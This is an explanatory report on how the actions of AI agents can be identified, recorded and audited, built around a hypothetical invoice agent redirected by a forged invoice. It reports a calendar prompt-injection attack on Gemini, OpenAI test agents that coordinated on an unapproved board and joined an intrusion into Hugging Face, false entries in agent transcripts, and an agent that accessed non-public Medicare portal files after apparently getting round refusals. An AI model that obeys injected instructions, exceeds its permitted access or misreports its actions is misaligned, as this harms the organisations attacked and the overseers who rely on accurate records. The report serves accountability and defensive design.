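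VeriTrade, a trading agent built to test the whole design, publishes proof with every trade. It fetches public market data through a TEE proxy and notarizes its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 because those contain secrets. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through the proxy.

VET has other limitations for Ana's job. The notary has to be honest, and anyone who stole its signing key could forge transcripts. Running the notary in a TEE reduces that risk but made 32-message sessions about 12% slower. The proofs don't establish freshness, so a host could present an old one as new. The formal model covers only a single agent that calls its tools in sequence. Grigor and colleagues leave parallel and hierarchical agents to future work, and Ana's job had both. The investigator would need proof that the helper's task message was the output of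 the third sub-agent, but VET doesn't yet define how to link two agents' traces.

### Proving the model's calculation

A notary can't tell which model wrote a reply. If the provider had quietly used a cheaper model, the transcript would be just as genuine. A cryptographic proof of inference deals with this by covering the calculation itself. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, W. With each reply y, it supplies a proof that

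y = F(W, x, r),

where F is the model's calculation, x is the prompt and r is the random seed used to choose words. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing about the weights beyond the truth of this statement.

Random tests can check a calculation with far less work than repeating it. Much of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that two n × n matrices A and B multiply to give C. The checker picks a random vector v, a column of n numbers, and tests whether A(Bv) = Cv. This takes about n² steps instead of the n³ of ordinary multiplication. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Proof systems apply related random tests to the whole calculation, and use commitments so that the checker doesn't need the weights.

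Making the proof takes most of the computation. According to *DiFR* (2025), the 2024 system zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds to generate commitments. The 2025 judgement by Grigor and colleagues that such proofs are practical only for small models is already out of date. Speakers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* described a gap of many orders of magnitude between proving and inference, but said it had been closing for two years. Two systems from November 2026 narrow it further.

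FlashProve, by Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators, proves that replies came from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 processor and uses between 72 and 94 times the processor time of ordinary inference. A 39-minute preparation covers about 16 million requests. An earlier system took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

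*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that FlashProve reaches 110 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests, and that by default each proof checks only one new token after a prompt. For a single request, *Maverick* (2026) reports 58.8 seconds, nearly as long as Ana's entire job. Solberg's system, also called Sable, proves a complete reply, including the random choice of words and the point where the reply stops. It proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents.

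Older and more general tools remain much slower. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM on a smaller model, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used the DeepProve system on ordinary processors. The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | What the proof covered | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
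| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 s | Not included |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 59 s | About 21 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 93 s | 19 s |

Neither new system would fit Ana's company without changes. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, which the helper's instructions and one invoice could use up. Sable has handled 16,384 tokens, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

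Both systems also generate proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary inference rounds differently from one machine to another. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve that version to customers, or the proof would describe a calculation that never happened. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to produce proofs without changing how providers serve their models. One of its main tests took 450 seconds on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of its zero-knowledge argument remains open.

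Weaker checks require much less computation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. In *Maverick*, the customer checks each reply as it arrives, which adds no work for the server but requires the customer to store 3.3 gigabytes of data for Llama 4.

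Someone can make a full proof after the helper's 13-second run has ended, provided that the prompt, the seed and the weights still exist. At a few cents per call, a company could wait until a supplier complains and prove only the disputed replies. But a proof made on day 21 shows only that the model gives a certain reply to a certain prompt, not when it did so. A dishonest company could write a new prompt that produces a convenient reply and prove that instead. To show what the helper's model received before 10:00:31, the investigator needs a record of the prompt that someone outside the company secured at the time.

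## Whether the identifier should name the software, the instance or the task

A saved prompt helps on day 21 only if the investigator can tell which agent received it, and that depends on what the agent's name refers to. Designers disagree about what it should refer to, and they can't include every option because the WIMSE draft by Campbell and colleagues allows only one workload identifier per credential. The choice also determines whether blocking a name stops every invoice agent in the company, everything running for Ana, or one copy of an agent.

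The payment system could identify the caller at 10:00:31 in four ways:

| What the identifier names | Example | What it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent as lasting software | invoice-helper | Every invoice helper the company has run |
| The task | ana/job-5312 | Everything done for Ana's request |
| The instance | helper-7 | One copy, which ran for 13 seconds |
| Nothing | Permission to edit suppliers for invoices 21 to 30 | Whoever held that permission |

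### One lasting name with an owner

With a lasting name, the investigator can find someone to ask. The helper is gone, but the company's directory still lists invoice-helper, the manager who owns it and its approval date. The investigator can also search for the name to find related edits. If invoice helpers had wrongly changed three other suppliers' details since the spring, one search would find all four edits, and the investigator would suspect the standing instructions before suspecting a single forged invoice. If every run had a new name, the four edits would look unrelated unless some other field connected them.

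In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a letter to NIST, the digital identity software company SpruceID asks for every agent to have a unique identifier within its operating environment. That identity would be persistent and tied to the organisation, while the agent's permissions would be short-lived and cover one task. A thief who copied the helper's permission would therefore have it only for Ana's job, which answers the objection that a lasting identity creates a lasting risk. The proposal doesn't help the investigator tell one copy of invoice-helper from another.

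### A new identity for every mission

Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral* argues instead that an agent should receive a new identity when it starts, lose it when the task ends, and pass none of its permissions to the next agent. In the essay's sample rule, the identifier contains the company, the user and a session number, and lasts 30 minutes. Anyone who finds such an identifier in a log can see that the agent was working for Ana, which neither "invoice-helper" nor "helper-7" shows.

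The essay's main evidence is an attack on Google's Gemini. Researchers at Tel Aviv University hid instructions in a calendar event. Gemini read the event, kept the instructions in memory, and carried them out days later when the user said "thank you". New identities would limit what a poisoned agent could reach, but they wouldn't have cleared Gemini's memory. A company that wants protection from this kind of attack also has to start each mission with an empty memory.

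It's also unclear where a mission begins and ends. The essay gives each agent an identity when it starts, so Ana's job would have six. But the essay's sample name distinguishes only sessions, and all six agents may share one. If they do, the investigator could trace the name to Ana but not to the helper.

Mark Novak, commenting below the essay, worries about the service that has to check every new agent. He thinks it would probably need "six-nines reliability", meaning that it works 99.9999% of the time, or fails for no more than about 32 seconds a year. A company paying invoices could surely tolerate more downtime, but no agent could start properly while the service was down.

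### A name for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) is an early proposal of this kind. It would give each instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session with Claude 3, an identifier that others could use to look up information attached to it. The paper compares these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out a particular Boeing 747 and can also lead to information about other 747s. Ana's investigator needs both kinds of information. The name helper-7 leads to the one conversation that contains the task message, and the attached information could lead to invoice-helper and its owner.

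Later work keeps the distinction but does not agree on how to name each instance. The WIMSE architecture lets an identifier name either the workload or the instance. Otsuka and colleagues assign different lifetimes to the things an identity can describe: a model stays the same until someone retrains it, a configured agent lasts for a session or task, and a workload is a short-lived process. In its response to a separate NIST request about agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026) notes that no standard way exists to distinguish agents that use the same model in different contexts.

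For the edit at 10:00:31, an instance name is the most useful of the four because it leads directly to the helper's records. It is much less useful for access rules. If the company ran 1,000 jobs like Ana's every day, it would create 6,000 names a day and 126,000 by day 21. They would be easy to store, but no administrator could list them in a rule beforehand, so the rules would have to refer to the kind of software or the task.

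### No name, only proof of authority

Flanagan observes that a service may not need to identify an agent, depending on the problem. The payment system can use a narrowed token, like the macaroon described earlier, to decide whether this caller may edit supplier 17's record without knowing the agent's name. Leaving out the name also makes it harder for services to link a person's activities.

Such a token would contain the restriction "only invoices 21 to 30", which would point the investigator to the third sub-agent's share of the work, but it wouldn't show whether the sub-agent or its helper made the edit. Flanagan herself suggests that the most compelling reason to identify an agent may be to work out who is liable when something goes wrong. Her argument is therefore a good reason not to base access decisions on names, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the records.

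### An agent copied in mid-task

Suppose, as before, that the host restores two copies of the third sub-agent from one saved state, and that both pay invoices 21 to 30. Ten suppliers receive their money twice. If the identifier is a lasting name or a task name, the log looks as if one agent lost track of its payments and made them again.

Instance names prevent this confusion only if the copies stop using the name they inherited. The framework has to detect when a snapshot is restored, obtain a new name for each copy and record which snapshot the copies came from. It should also retire the old name, since both copies inherited it equally. A hardware key that the snapshot doesn't capture would help enforce this, at least when a copy starts on another machine.

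Proof of authority works surprisingly well here. If the permission to pay each invoice can be used only once, the payment system rejects the second payment and nobody loses money. The record wouldn't show that there were two copies, but there would be much less to investigate.

### An agent resumed from a saved state

If the host pauses the third sub-agent at 10:00:40 and resumes it at 14:00 on another machine with the same conversation, it is still the same instance by Chan and colleagues' example, because the chat session continues. Under SPIRE, which gives identities to processes, it is a new instance. Two designers who agree that every instance needs its own name could therefore disagree about whether the resumed agent needs a new one.

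The investigator needs to identify both the conversation and the run. A forged invoice that the agent read in the morning could explain an edit it made in the afternoon, so the conversation must keep one identifier throughout. The machine's logs belong to a particular run, so each run needs its own identifier too. OpenClaw already keeps separate session and run identifiers, and other frameworks could do the same.

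A task name can stay the same after the morning's 30-minute credential has expired. The expiry is useful because the company has to decide again whether Ana's request still stands. The same is true of an agent that has only a short-lived permission. In both cases, the forged invoice remains in the agent's conversation after the new credential is issued.

### An agent whose model changes during the run

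In the third case, the model provider has an outage at 10:00:25, and the framework sends the helper's next call to a different model, without any copying or pausing. The process, the key and the conversation stay the same, so a name for the software, the task or the instance can stay the same too. But the request to change the bank details came from a model that hadn't made any of the helper's earlier decisions.

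Some schemes make the model part of the identity. Unmitigated Risk would include the model type in the credential's fixed claims, so after the switch at 10:00:25 the helper's credential would list a model it no longer used. Under VET, the framework by Grigor and colleagues, the helper would get a new identifier at the switch. This identifies the model more accurately, but the investigator then has to discover that the two identifiers belong to one run.

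It seems simpler to keep the model out of the name and record it with every call. The investigator could then see which model replied just before 10:00:31 and search for everything else that model did. If the company had approved only the original model for payment work, the helper's permission should end when the model changes. The company can write that into its access rules without renaming anything.

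### When the software applies a different rule

Even if a company has written rules for these cases, its software may handle them differently. The audit that Case proposes in *Operational Identity*, which could catch a mismatched trace identifier, also works for agents' names.

One of Case's examples is a version field that goes up with every edit to a text. At Ana's company, the instructions for invoice-helper might have three versions. Version 2 corrects a typing error, and version 3 reorders the sections without changing what they require. The company has declared that an agent stays the same as long as its instructions require the same things, so all three versions belong to one agent. But the software puts the version number in the identifier, so the one agent gets three identifiers. An investigator who searches for invoice-helper-v3 will miss a bad edit that version 1 made in the spring.

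A mismatch doesn't immediately show its cause. Versions 1 and 2 have different names although nobody reordered anything, because the software treats every edit as creating a new agent. A manager who compares only versions 1 and 3 might conclude that the reordering specifically caused the new name. Case warns that mistaking one kind of divergence for another leads to the wrong repair.

Case's audit needs exactly one declared rule to compare with, and otherwise its verdict is "indeterminate". Many companies would probably get that verdict, since few have had reason to decide whether a restored copy is the same agent. The audit also covers only the mechanisms that someone has disclosed or found, so a company could pass and later discover that its billing system had been assigning agent names by a rule of its own.

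Records are best kept under an instance name linked to the lasting name of the software, the task and the conversation. Access rules can use the software or the task instead. The company should write down what should happen to the name when an agent is copied, resumed or given a new model, then stage each event once and compare the names in every log.

### Client software and client instances at IETF 127

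OAuth has the same ambiguity. An OAuth client identifier names the program that asks for a token, and a phone app with a million installations may use one identifier for all of them. Flanagan reports that a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups at IETF 127 examined the assumptions behind these identifiers. In her view, the community hasn't always been precise about whether it means the software or a particular instance of it.

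Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent, and asks what the service dealing with the sub-agent needs to know. She answers that it depends on the service, and that not everyone in a transaction needs every detail. In Ana's case, the payment system needs the helper's permissions at 10:00:31, while the investigator needs the helper's instance name 21 days later. The payment system might therefore have to log a name that it doesn't need itself. Flanagan is describing a discussion and doesn't report a decision.

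OAuth already has fields for both names. RFC 7591, a 2015 standard that lets programs register themselves, has a client identifier that should vary between instances and a software identifier that should be the same for all of them. The helper could have registered at 10:00:20 and received its own client identifier, but that would add a call to the start of a 13-second run, and the server would accumulate thousands of registrations for agents that no longer exist.

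### NIST's questions and the answers it received

In February 2026, NIST asked the public whether an AI agent's identity metadata should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether its identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The questions appeared in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which described a possible project to demonstrate how companies could apply identity standards to agents.

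Booth and colleagues' list of standards to consider was conservative. It included OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts across systems. SCIM would suit a lasting invoice-helper account, but creating and removing an account in every system for a 13-second helper would be a lot of work for little benefit. The list omitted decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, two newer formats that many advocates of a new layer favour, partly because the project was to begin with agents inside enterprises and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

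NIST received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) puts the number of formal responses at over 600. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, told a conference that respondents were divided between evolutionary and revolutionary standards, and that more favored the evolutionary approach. Biometric Update doesn't say how many were on each side. Respondents volunteered their views, and some sell identity products, so the majority view is limited evidence of what would work.

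The centre that runs the project has posted a summary of the comments to an online resource hub, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use in place of "AI".) NIST has also drawn on the comments in two blog posts. *Back to the Future*, from August, mostly agrees with the evolutionary camp. It recommends that agents have their own unique identifiers, bound to the user or system operating them, and treats established standards as the foundation for future protocols.

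*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the October post by Booth and three co-authors (2026), sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. That would rule out using payments-agent as a shared account for all six of Ana's agents. It doesn't clearly settle whether four copies of invoice-agent are one agent or four. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

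### Registries, decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

An agent registry is a directory of agents, usually with their owners and permissions. NIST notes that many vendors are building them. A registry is a good place for lasting names, and it could also hold instance names if the framework added them automatically. But it has to keep entries for agents that have ended. If it removed helper-7 at 10:00:33 to stay up to date, the investigator couldn't look it up later.

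A decentralised identifier is a name that leads to a public key without depending on one central authority. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardised the format in 2022. In the simplest version, did:key, the name encodes the public key. The framework could generate a key pair for the helper at 10:00:20 and have a globally unique name without calling any server, and the investigator could recover the public key from that name on day 21. Another version, did:web, points to a file on a website, which the company could have changed or deleted by day 21.

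A did:key name doesn't show who is behind it, so it needs a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement in a standard W3C format. Ana's company could sign a statement that this name belongs to a helper started by invoice-agent-3, and that the helper may edit supplier 17's record until 10:00:50. If an outside firm hosted the database, it could check the signature without joining the company's identity system.

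Some respondents who accepted existing standards also wanted NIST to include these formats. astral100 (2026), in *Re*, accepted the enterprise standards but asked for decentralised identifiers and the AT Protocol, the open protocol behind the social network Bluesky, to cover open networks. The Digital Chamber, a trade association, counts verifiable credentials among the mature standards that NIST should extend rather than replace.

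Others want a new architecture. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Identity and Access Management* describes shortcomings in OAuth 2.1 and two common login standards, and proposes verifiable agent identifiers in a decentralised design. In a comment on NIST's August post, someone from Hushmesh, a company working on such a system, argues that an agent depends on the servers, operators and key management of whoever runs it. When agents from several companies work together, each company has to trust all the others' arrangements, and the dependencies accumulate. The commenter wants cryptographic identifiers that make each dependency checkable.

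Otsuka and colleagues likewise conclude that agents need identity infrastructure designed from first principles, but they rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as available and OAuth as partly adequate. Of the protocols they review, only SAML, an older login standard built for people using browsers, fails outright. These ratings are at least as consistent with extending current standards as with starting over.

The case for a new layer is weak inside Ana's company, because a certificate can already contain an instance name and the company controls every system that has to accept it. The case is stronger when the database belongs to another firm, and NIST's early decision to cover consumer uses as well will bring many such situations into scope. Even then, the host has to decide whether to trust the company's signature, whatever format is used. A decentralised identifier also doesn't determine whether a resumed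 agent keeps its old name.

### A trial with seeded incidents

Much of this disagreement could be tested. Researchers could run agents in a simulated company, plant known incidents, and give investigators logs that differ only in which of the four naming schemes they use. If the logs differed in other ways, the trial might measure how complete they were instead. For each incident, the investigators would try to find the agent responsible, the person it was working for and the cause. The researchers would count correct answers, wrong accusations and hours spent.

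The choice of incidents would affect the result, because a single bad edit like the helper's favours instance names, while four similar edits over several months favour a lasting name. The trial would need both kinds, along with incidents involving agents that someone had copied, resumed or switched to another model. Some incidents should cross company boundaries, with half the investigators using ordinary certificates and half using verifiable credentials, to test whether the new formats help.

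A trial comparing the four schemes wouldn't have to be very large. If investigators found the right agent 90% of the time under one scheme and 60% under another, about 32 independent investigations per scheme, or 128 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Smaller differences would require many more. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. NIST already plans laboratory demonstrations with commercial products as part of its project, so it could plant the incidents there.

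## Who can be trusted to write the record

Some program has to record the helper's name, whichever one the company picks, beside the change of bank details, and designers disagree about which program should do it. The helper could report its own actions, or the host (the framework and the machine it runs on) or the payment system that receives the call could record them. An outside firm could also record the traffic between the host and the payment system, so that neither controls the record.

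| Recorder | What it can record about the change | What it misses | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helper | The task message, the invoice, the account number it asked for and its stated reason | Whether the payment system saved that number, and everything if the helper crashes first | The helper's model, which a forged invoice may have misled |
| The host | Which agent started the helper, the text sent to the model, the model's reply and the tool call | Anything the helper does outside the framework, and what the payment system did with the call | Ana's company and whoever runs the machine |
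| The payment system | The request as it arrived, the credential, and the old and new account numbers | Ana's request, the invoice and the task message | Whoever runs the payment system |
| An independent recorder on the connection | The request and the reply, timed by its own clock | Calls that go around it, and whether the reply was true | The outside firm and whoever routes calls through it |

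Only the first two records can contain the invoice, and only the third has direct evidence of what the database saved. The investigator would like all four. In practice, people disagree about which record a company should pay for first and which one a reader should believe when two conflict.

### The agent's own account

An agent is the only recorder that can give a reason for what it did, but that reason may be unreliable. In their survey of research on agent tracing, Wang and colleagues classify each link in a record by its origin. A link is "instrumented" if the surrounding software wrote it as the event happened, "inferred" if a person or a model judged it afterwards, and "declared" if the agent reported it. They rate declared links as the weakest.

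The framework can log directly that helper-7 called the payment system. But if the helper writes that it changed the account number because of invoice 27, the link between the invoice and the edit is only declared. A model may cite a document it didn't use, or act on one it never mentions. Wang and colleagues also treat a model's written reasoning as declared, because the model produced that text and it doesn't show the calculation behind the edit.

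They also classify claims about responsibility as inferred, because a log can't show that the edit wouldn't have happened without the third sub-agent's message.

The agent's explanation is still a useful lead, but there is little reason to have the agent keep its own record. The host handles every word the model produces, so it can save the explanation along with everything else, and the host usually survives if the agent crashes.

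### The host as recorder

Kühlewind and Birkholz allow the process that hosts an agent to act as its recorder, because this is simpler to deploy. They warn that such a recorder could collude with the agent, and suggest either using an independent recorder or registering the records in a transparency log. An independent recorder is the stronger remedy, because registration only stops the host from changing the records later.

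Their draft also calls for a record format that distinguishes the recorder's signing identity from the agent's when the two are separate. If the framework signs an entry with its own key and names helper-7 as the actor, a reader on day 21 can tell that the account is the framework's, but if it signs with the helper's key, the same entry looks like the helper's own statement.

A record keeper's independence is also easy to overstate. The separate service in the audit architecture and the outside custodian in Emirdag's draft both depend on what the company's own software sends them, so they can keep a record safe without having observed the event. An outside firm can witness the edit only if it sees the traffic itself, as the notary does in the web proofs that Grigor and colleagues use.

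The payment system is already this kind of witness. Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to record each request as they received it, rather than as the agent reported it. If the helper's record of the new number differs from the payment system's, the payment system's record is the better source for what it received, provided its operator is honest.

### Telling agents apart in the Hugging Face incident

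The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, shows how reliable these records are when many agents are involved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

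On 8 July OpenAI began tests that launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Each agent had a single test task, but some evidently ran for more than a day, much longer than Ana's helper.

The number of agents involved depends on whether one counts those that OpenAI launched, those that used the board or those that joined the attack. A chart in the web version by Wijk and colleagues has one line for each of the 533 agents active on the board in the period shown, over 90% of which quickly joined in. Counts like these need a record that separates one run from another. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each from a single run.

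The names were less reliable, because the agents chose them. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A later agent with the same task picked a similar name to distinguish itself. Wijk and colleagues, three experienced investigators with access to the transcripts, thought for weeks that "PHASEONE" was a phase in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit, in mid-August, that it referred to an agent. The framework could have prevented this mistake by assigning each instance a name and writing it into every message.

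They also had to reconstruct timestamps, which they warn may be slightly wrong. A small error hardly matters for an incident that lasted days, but Ana's investigator has to order two events that are three seconds apart. They could not explain why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, when a large part of two batches with different start times ended together. An end record giving the reason for each stop is easy to keep and would probably have answered the question.

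Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all of them small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A transcript can still be useful even if it is unreliable in places. The best check on a doubtful entry is a record of the same action from a system the agent doesn't control.

An outside investigator can check how a company interprets its records, but can't supply what the company failed to record. METR's investigation was independent in that METR took no payment for it, but the evidence came from OpenAI. After the second visit, the investigators reported that their data was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a broader set of transcripts for the third. The data still lacked a small fraction of the relevant communication. The investigators had too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public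 information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its agents to it on 20 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The victim went public before the company running the agents had made the connection, although OpenAI's systems had held the agents' messages since 8 July. The dates don't show when OpenAI began looking or how long its search took.

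The same article describes a much faster response at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During one of its evaluations, monitoring at the edge of the host detected unusual data leaving a test system, and the team contained the incident within an hour. The Institute ran both the test and the monitoring, so it didn't have to ask another organisation whose agent it was. Detecting the incident also didn't depend on the agent's own transcript.

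### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent, working on a task about medical spending, gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, taken from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event | Days since access |
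|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

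Other reports date the access to 18 June. Both dates are right, because 4 am on 19 June in eastern Australia was still 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time. An investigator who compared the two parties' logs by date alone could easily miss that they record the same access.

The portal should have had the best record of the breach, since every request went through it. No published account makes clear what its logs showed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The logs may have held clear traces that nobody examined, or they may have held nothing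 useful. Only the first case would count in favour of service-side records.

The missing logs also left what happened open to dispute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was repeatedly refused and found a way around the refusals. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reviewed archived copies of the site and found that its code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have needed a workaround. By 25 September neither side had released the agent's activity logs. OpenAI's email and the confirmed vulnerability now make an innocent explanation less likely. But the public still has only the two parties' descriptions, while a request log from the portal could show whether the portal first refused the agent and what it then returned.

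Refused requests should have their own log entries. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister's view that the agent's contacts with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal" and reached only public information. The documents tabled in November show that at one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data. Both accounts can be true, but a log of only successful requests would have supported the deputy prime minister's view and left out the failed attempt.

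Supporters of host-side records can point out that OpenAI found the breach from its own data when the portal's operator hadn't. According to Information Age, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, using its models to help review about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review covers agent tests back to November 2025.

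Much of the delay depended on when OpenAI looked and when it chose to tell anyone. At least 29 days passed between its internal note and its email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that by October the company was monitoring models in training in real time and had alerted the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours. Real-time monitoring helps the company notice incidents sooner, but how soon it tells anyone still depends on its willingness to report. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that disclosure is still at companies' discretion, and that Australia has accepted recommendations to make immediate reporting compulsory. Until it is compulsory, a host's record helps outsiders only if the host decides to share it.

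### How well existing systems protect their traces

Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance for a trace: it may be merely logged, tamper-evident, or attested. None of the system descriptions they reviewed established either of the two higher levels. That includes the description of PROV-AGENT, which would have let Ana's investigator follow the account number back to the second sub-agent. They conclude that a trace in such a system is only as trustworthy as the party holding it.

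The finding covers only published descriptions, so a system may have protections that its developers didn't write about. The survey's 71 works include 17 preprints that no journal or conference had accepted. These cluster in areas such as observability and runtime enforcement, so Wang and colleagues advise giving their conclusions less weight there. Even so, a company that installs a research tracing system shouldn't assume it can defend the trace against an accusation of tampering. It would have to add a tamper-evident log or trusted hardware itself.

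### Finding gaps by comparing records

A single record can't show that it is complete. If the framework's log contains no change to supplier 17's bank details, either no change was made or the framework failed to record it. A second record, from a program that fails for different reasons, can show which. For example, the company could compare the framework's tool calls with the payment system's entries every night, matching them by a request number that both store.

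| Framework's record | Payment system's record | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| helper-7 asks for the change | No entry | The request never arrived, the payment system didn't log it, someone deleted the entry, or the framework's record is false |
| No entry | helper-7 makes the change | The helper acted outside the framework, someone else used its credential, or the framework lost its record |
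| New account ends in 4471 | New account ends in 9038 | A program altered the number on the way, or one record is false |
| New account ends in 9038 | New account ends in 9038 | Both are right, or someone falsified both |

The second row is the most urgent because it means money-related changes are reaching the payment system from a source the framework can't account for. In Ana's case, a nightly comparison would have flagged the edit on the first evening if the helper had acted outside the framework. It wouldn't have helped if a forged invoice had misled the helper and both systems had recorded the edit accurately, because the records would still have matched.

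The comparison can even give a rough idea of how many changes are missing from both records. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two separate catches. If m changes appear in both records, a only in the framework's and b only in the payment system's, the estimated number missing from both is

a × b / m.

Suppose that, after the company removes requests the payment system refused, one month's records show 950 changes in both, 50 only in the framework's and 30 only in the payment system's. The estimated number of changes missing from both is 50 × 30 / 950, or about 1.6. The formula assumes that a change missing from one record is no more likely to be missing from the other. If a power failure stopped both logs, or an administrator deleted entries from both, that assumption would fail and the true number would be higher.

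Missing evidence is worth recording too. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that when hardware evidence for an action is unavailable, the action record can include its absence as a fact relevant to the audit. A payment system could likewise record that a request arrived without a trace identifier. The investigator would then know that the identifier was already missing at 10:00:31 and would not have to wonder whether someone removed it later.

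This method works best inside one company or between companies with a contract. The Medicare portal had no such contract with OpenAI, so it had no agent-side record to compare with its own until the email arrived. When the parties have no contract, a complete record depends on each side keeping its own and on someone having the right to demand both.

### A service that won't record, and parties that collude

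Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture can't deal with a hostile service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary. Suppose an outside firm hosts the supplier database and keeps no log of edits, or says that it keeps none. Ana's company can show what its framework sent, but it has no second record to compare that with. It could require a signed acknowledgment for each edit and stop using a host that won't provide one. It could also get a notarized copy of the connection without the host's cooperation, which would show what the host's server replied, though the reply could be false.

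They also concede that the design doesn't help if the operators in every role collude. At a small company, one IT department may run the framework, the payment system and the audit store, so a single administrator could control every role without conspiring with another firm.

Colluding parties usually don't control all the evidence. Ana's misdirected payment went through at least one bank, whose record shows the receiving account and the time. The supplier's own statement shows no payment. Neither record identifies the agent that made the edit, but both limit what the colluding parties could claim.

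Kühlewind and Birkholz's third limit is the alignment of the agent's model, meaning whether it pursues what its users intend. An accurate record from four honest recorders wouldn't have stopped the helper from redirecting the money.

A company like Ana's should therefore put different people in charge of the framework's record and the payment system's record, and send both promptly to an outside log. If the two records differ on what happened to the bank details, the company should rely on the payment system's, unless that system's operator has a stake in the answer.

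### Measuring what each recorder misses

That recommendation is based on reasoning and a few incidents. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to measure how often each recorder misses an action and how often it records one falsely. Nobody appears to have published either rate for working agents. A trial with planted incidents, like the one suggested for naming schemes, could measure both if all four recorders covered the same jobs. The researchers would crash some helpers, let others act outside the framework, and make the payment system drop a few entries.

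If a recorder catches all n changes in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that a host misses fewer than one change in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 changes without a miss.

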